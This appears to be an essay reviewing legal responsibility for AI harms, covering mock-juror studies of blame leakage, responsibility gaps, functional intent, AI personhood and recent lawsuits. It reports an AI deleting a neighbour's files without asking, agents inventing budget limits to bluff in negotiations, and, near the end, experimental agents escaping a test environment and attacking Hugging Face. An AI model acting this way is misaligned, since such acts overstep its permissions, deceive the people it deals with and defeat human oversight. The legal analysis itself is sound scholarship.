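- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer, one of them with AI, and shares them online. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI system's diet, ignores its advice to see a doctor, and damages his kidneys by fasting, which a friend had suggested.
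- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It finds the server full and deletes old files without asking, most of them belonging to a neighbour's shop.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one. That share is far smaller than in Lima and colleagues' study, where nearly three-quarters of participants held a machine at least slightly responsible. The legal training may partly explain the difference, as may the stories, which included two humans and a company that participants could blame.

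Participants blamed the AI mostly when its output had clearly caused the damage. They assigned it some fault in 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% of those about the lost data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had not checked with anyone before deleting the files. Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company behind it allowed this.

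How much of a mind participants saw in AI hardly predicted how much they blamed it. The fault they assigned to the AI system correlated at 0.12 with how much agency they attributed to AI and at 0.11 with how much experience they attributed to it. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals rule out correlations much above 0.25.

This is weak evidence that perceived mind doesn't matter, because participants rated the minds of different machines from those in the stories. The mind questions came at the end, with instructions to forget the systems in the stories and think of those participants used themselves, such as ChatGPT. Somebody could think ChatGPT has no mind and still have imagined the file-deleting system as a careless assistant. Joo, who asked about the AI in the story itself, found that people who saw more of a mind in it held it more responsible.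 Answers to the two agency questions, about planning and self-control, were also rather inconsistent, which would weaken any correlation. None of the questions was about awareness.

### Where the machine's share goes

Participants then learned that the AI system was not a legal person and could bear no fault. They divided the fault again, this time among the victim, the user and the deployer, which in these stories was the company that had also developed the AI system.

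Three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then handled the AI's 15% quite differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One kept the others in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
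| One moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Dividing each remaining share by 85%, the total without the AI's share, keeps them in proportion. The victim's share rises from 10% to 11.8%, the deployer's from 40% to 47.1%, and the user's from 35% to 41.2%.

The choice makes a large difference to the victim. Suppose victims lose compensation in proportion to their own fault and each defendant pays only its own share. The manuscript's author would get $90,000 under the first juror's split, $88,000 under the second's and $75,000 under the last's. If the user had no money, the author would get $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000. The last juror had originally put 40% of the fault on the deployer, so removing the AI from the list would save the deployer $10,000.

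Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of fault from the AI to the victim or user "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. One measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, and counts any answer in which the victim and user together gained fault instead. This happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73%. Fault moved to the user alone in 31 of them, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. The other measure counts only answers in which the victim or user gained more than their proportional share at the deployer's expense. By that measure there was leakage in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (It leaves out two answers that had given the AI all the fault, because there are no other shares to scale up.)

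The 73% depends on the legal opinion that a company should answer for its AI system as an employer answers for an employee. That opinion has good arguments behind it, but it sets a demanding standard for the kidnapping and the diet, where the deployer had not contributed to the harm. The 27% is better evidence that people see the humans differently once they can no longer blame the machine. Even this figure may include some second thoughts, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

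Participants were much less inclined to change their findings to suit the legal consequences. Some learned a rule under which a small change in fault makes a large difference in money, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who bears half the fault. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not heard of it. One participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the deployer had led the user to think the data would be safe, though the story did not say so. None of the explanations mentioned the money.

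Nguyen and colleagues therefore think legislators could safely make negligent deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, which means that the victim can collect the full award from either of them. In the example, the author could collect $75,000 from the deployer even if the user was penniless. He would not recover the $15,000 he lost when the last juror assigned him more of the fault.

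Real juries might behave differently. The participants all had university degrees and worked alone from a one-paragraph story, whereas jurors hear lawyers argue about who was at fault and then have to agree with one another.

### Is anybody left to blame?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. Suppose a delivery robot learns from experience that it can save time by cutting through a playground, and hits a child there. Its engineers did not write that route and may not have foreseen it. Blaming them seems unfair, and the robot cannot take the blame instead.

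John Danaher (2016) described a "retribution gap". After a serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. A robot cannot deserve punishment, and engineers who took every reasonable precaution do not deserve it either. Danaher worried that people would then pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts.

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, propose a "satisfaction gap" between what the public wants done about harm by AI and what the legal system delivers. Because this gap depends on how people feel, it could exist even if the law had found the right person to punish. They cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by punishing something other than the apparent cause of their suffering. They also describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra (2004) in which a computer program gave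 people an unfair share of money. Participants gave up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

Critics of the responsibility gap reply that the law rarely requires anyone to have foreseen the particular act. An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work, and the keeper of a dog known to bite is liable when it bites again. The robot's engineers decided to let it learn its own routes among pedestrians, even though they did not foresee the playground. Gervais and Nay would ask whether the company knew that decision carried an unjustifiable risk. Abbott and Sarch, whom Ungless and colleagues cite, propose that every AI system should have an official "responsible person" who is liable for its crimes. They accept that punishing an AI system might deter other developers and express condemnation, but think the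 drawbacks outweigh these benefits.

These replies handle compensation well, because strict liability can make a company pay even if nobody there did anything wrong. They handle retribution less well, since making a careful company pay does not make it deserve punishment. That may not matter if people come to see such cases as accidents. Many people can accept that nobody deserves punishment when a careful driver hits a child who ran into the road. This is harder with machines, because a majority of Lima and colleagues' participants wanted to punish the machine at least a little.

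Researchers also disagree about whether punishing a machine would achieve anything. The philosopher Trystan Goetze compares blame without a responsible subject to "shouting into the void", and allows only that it might bring some emotional relief. Ungless and colleagues think that relief is worth having, and that publicly condemning an AI system could show developers what people expect of the next one. But it is unclear what would count as punishment. People may not see deleting a program as harming it, and other copies may exist.

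Nobody has measured how large the satisfaction gap is. Some people seem willing to accept a human or corporate substitute. One of the mock jurors moved the AI's share to its maker because somebody has to bear the burden if a machine can't. Kneer and Christen's participants held a general more responsible for a war crime when the pilot was an AI. But neither study asked whether people were satisfied with the result. An experiment could show people the same accident with different endings, such as a fine for the company, a ban on the robot or the deletion of its software, and ask after each whether justice had been done.

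### Intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay think courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind, because courts already do something similar with humans and companies. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had looked serious. Corporations have no minds, but courts have convicted them of crimes that require intent by attributing their employees' intent to them. US statutes also recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" when no human has looked at the transaction.

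On this functional view, intent is a tool for deciding who is bound by an agreement, who is to blame and who owes extra care. The useful question about an AI system is then whether treating its conduct as intentional would help to answer these questions in a particular kind of case. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts consider five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
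- whether its designers made it likely that people would rely on it
- whether anybody can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting is, for example whether it deals with children

They tested the first two with AI agents. In 50 trials, an agent had to build server software while files went missing and settings became corrupted. It often changed its approach and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Courts often infer a person's purpose from this kind of persistence and adaptation.

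The experiments are less persuasive about intention than about risk. When a burglar finds the door locked and tries the window, a jury infers that he meant to get in, but the jury already knows that people have intentions. Making the same inference about software assumes that software can have intentions, which sceptics deny. Gervais and Nay accept that their results do not show that the software has a mind, but reply that it does not need one for legal purposes. For those purposes, the negotiation experiment may be the more useful of the two, because a company that has read about it cannot easily claim that it never expected its agent to bluff. The evidence is preliminary, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran both experiments and made the initial evaluation with little human steering.

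Another objection is that several of the factors have little to do with intention. A system does not act more intentionally because nobody can explain it or because its users are children. These are reasons to make somebody pay, and a court could state them without mentioning intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), whom Gervais and Nay cite, describe AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions, and discuss holding actors to a standard of reasonable behaviour as one way for the law to deal with such agents. For the delivery robot, the same company would usually be liable under either approach. The results could differ where a legal claim requires intent, such as fraud by an agent that lied in a negotiation.

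Gervais and Nay do not extend the idea to punishing machines. They think a system could count as acting intentionally in a civil case without being capable of criminal guilt, which they reserve for those it makes sense to blame and punish.

### Should a machine be a legal person?

Some scholars would close the gaps by giving AI systems legal personhood, which would let a system own property, make contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Supporters point out that a company is a legal person without being conscious. Gabriel Hallevy has gone further and proposed direct criminal liability for AI systems, with penalties such as deletion or community service.

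The mock jurors' figures show one problem with making AI systems legal persons. If the AI system in the manuscript story were a legal person with 15% of the fault and no money, and each party paid only its own share, the author would collect $40,000 from the deployer and $35,000 from the user but would not recover the other $15,000. Under present law, a juror might at least assign the AI's share to the deployer. Compulsory insurance for AI systems could cover that share, but somebody would have to pay the premiums, and a legislature could require companies to buy insurance without making their software a legal person.

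Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) argue that companies could use an artificial person to absorb liability that would otherwise fall on them. Gervais and Nay share this worry and add that personhood brings assumptions about rights and moral standing that aren't needed to compensate a victim, and that an AI system could change into a "different" person. They compare AI systems to animals, which pursue goals and adapt to obstacles, but whose owners the law has generally held responsible.

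Defenders of personhood can reply that it need not bring all these consequences. Buocz and Eisenberger (2023) see personhood as only a bundle of legal rules, so a legislature could require an AI system to carry insurance without giving it any rights. Gervais and Nay answer that if the rules already place the duties on developers, deployers and users, also calling the AI system a person adds nothing.

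Air Canada tried an argument close to the one Bryson and colleagues feared. Its chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. As Ungless and colleagues put it, the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's accuracy as for the content of its website. The ruling did not depend on whether the chatbot knew it was wrong. The decision does not bind other courts, and the damages were only about C$650.

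Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and the environment, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient. Legal personhood is separate from sentience, since companies are legal persons and dogs, which feel pain, are not. A statute can determine who may be sued but not whether a machine is sentient, and it may not change what jurors believe.

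### What the machine's makers knew

Recent lawsuits in the United States focus on what AI companies knew or should have known. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* arose from the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case, but did not decide whether the company was liable. According to Gervais and Nay, the court looked at how the company had designed the chatbot and whether it could have foreseen such dependence, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

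Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, combines several of the legal standards. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of releasing ChatGPT knowing it was harmful. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the complaint has two counts of negligence and two of product liability, and that it alleges "reckless and willful conduct" by the chief executive, Sam Altman. If the state cannot prove what Altman knew, it could still win on the counts that do not require awareness.

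A Colorado law passed in May 2026 covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people. It replaces the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect in January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that the law sets out how to allocate fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits. Each bears fault in proportion to its part in the discrimination, and the software bears none. The law firm Finnegan notes that a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose. The rule covers only discrimination suits, so it would not apply to the pedestrian's injuries.

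The European Union has moved further towards strict liability. Its new rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product, and apply to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its maker was careless or knew of the defect, but will still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can presume some of this if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

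Those rules would help a pedestrian hit by a robot with a faulty brake. They would probably not help the shop owner in the data-loss story, because they do not cover data used for business. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but later withdrew it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over AI behaviour that looked far more deliberate than a brake failure. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them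 in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

In its complaint, California takes the intentional stance towards the models, describing them as deceptive and adversarial. But the state's case does not depend on what the models intended. The claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

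OpenAI has not blamed its agents the way Air Canada seemed to blame its chatbot. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a spokesperson said that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards. That defence could work against OpenAI, because a reasonable lab would foresee a problem that every lab has identified.

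Four days before California sued, four non-profit groups made a similar case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) stresses that the companies' agents carried out attacks without human control. This lack of control is part of the accusation, whereas Matthias saw it as a reason to doubt that the makers of a machine could fairly be held responsible.
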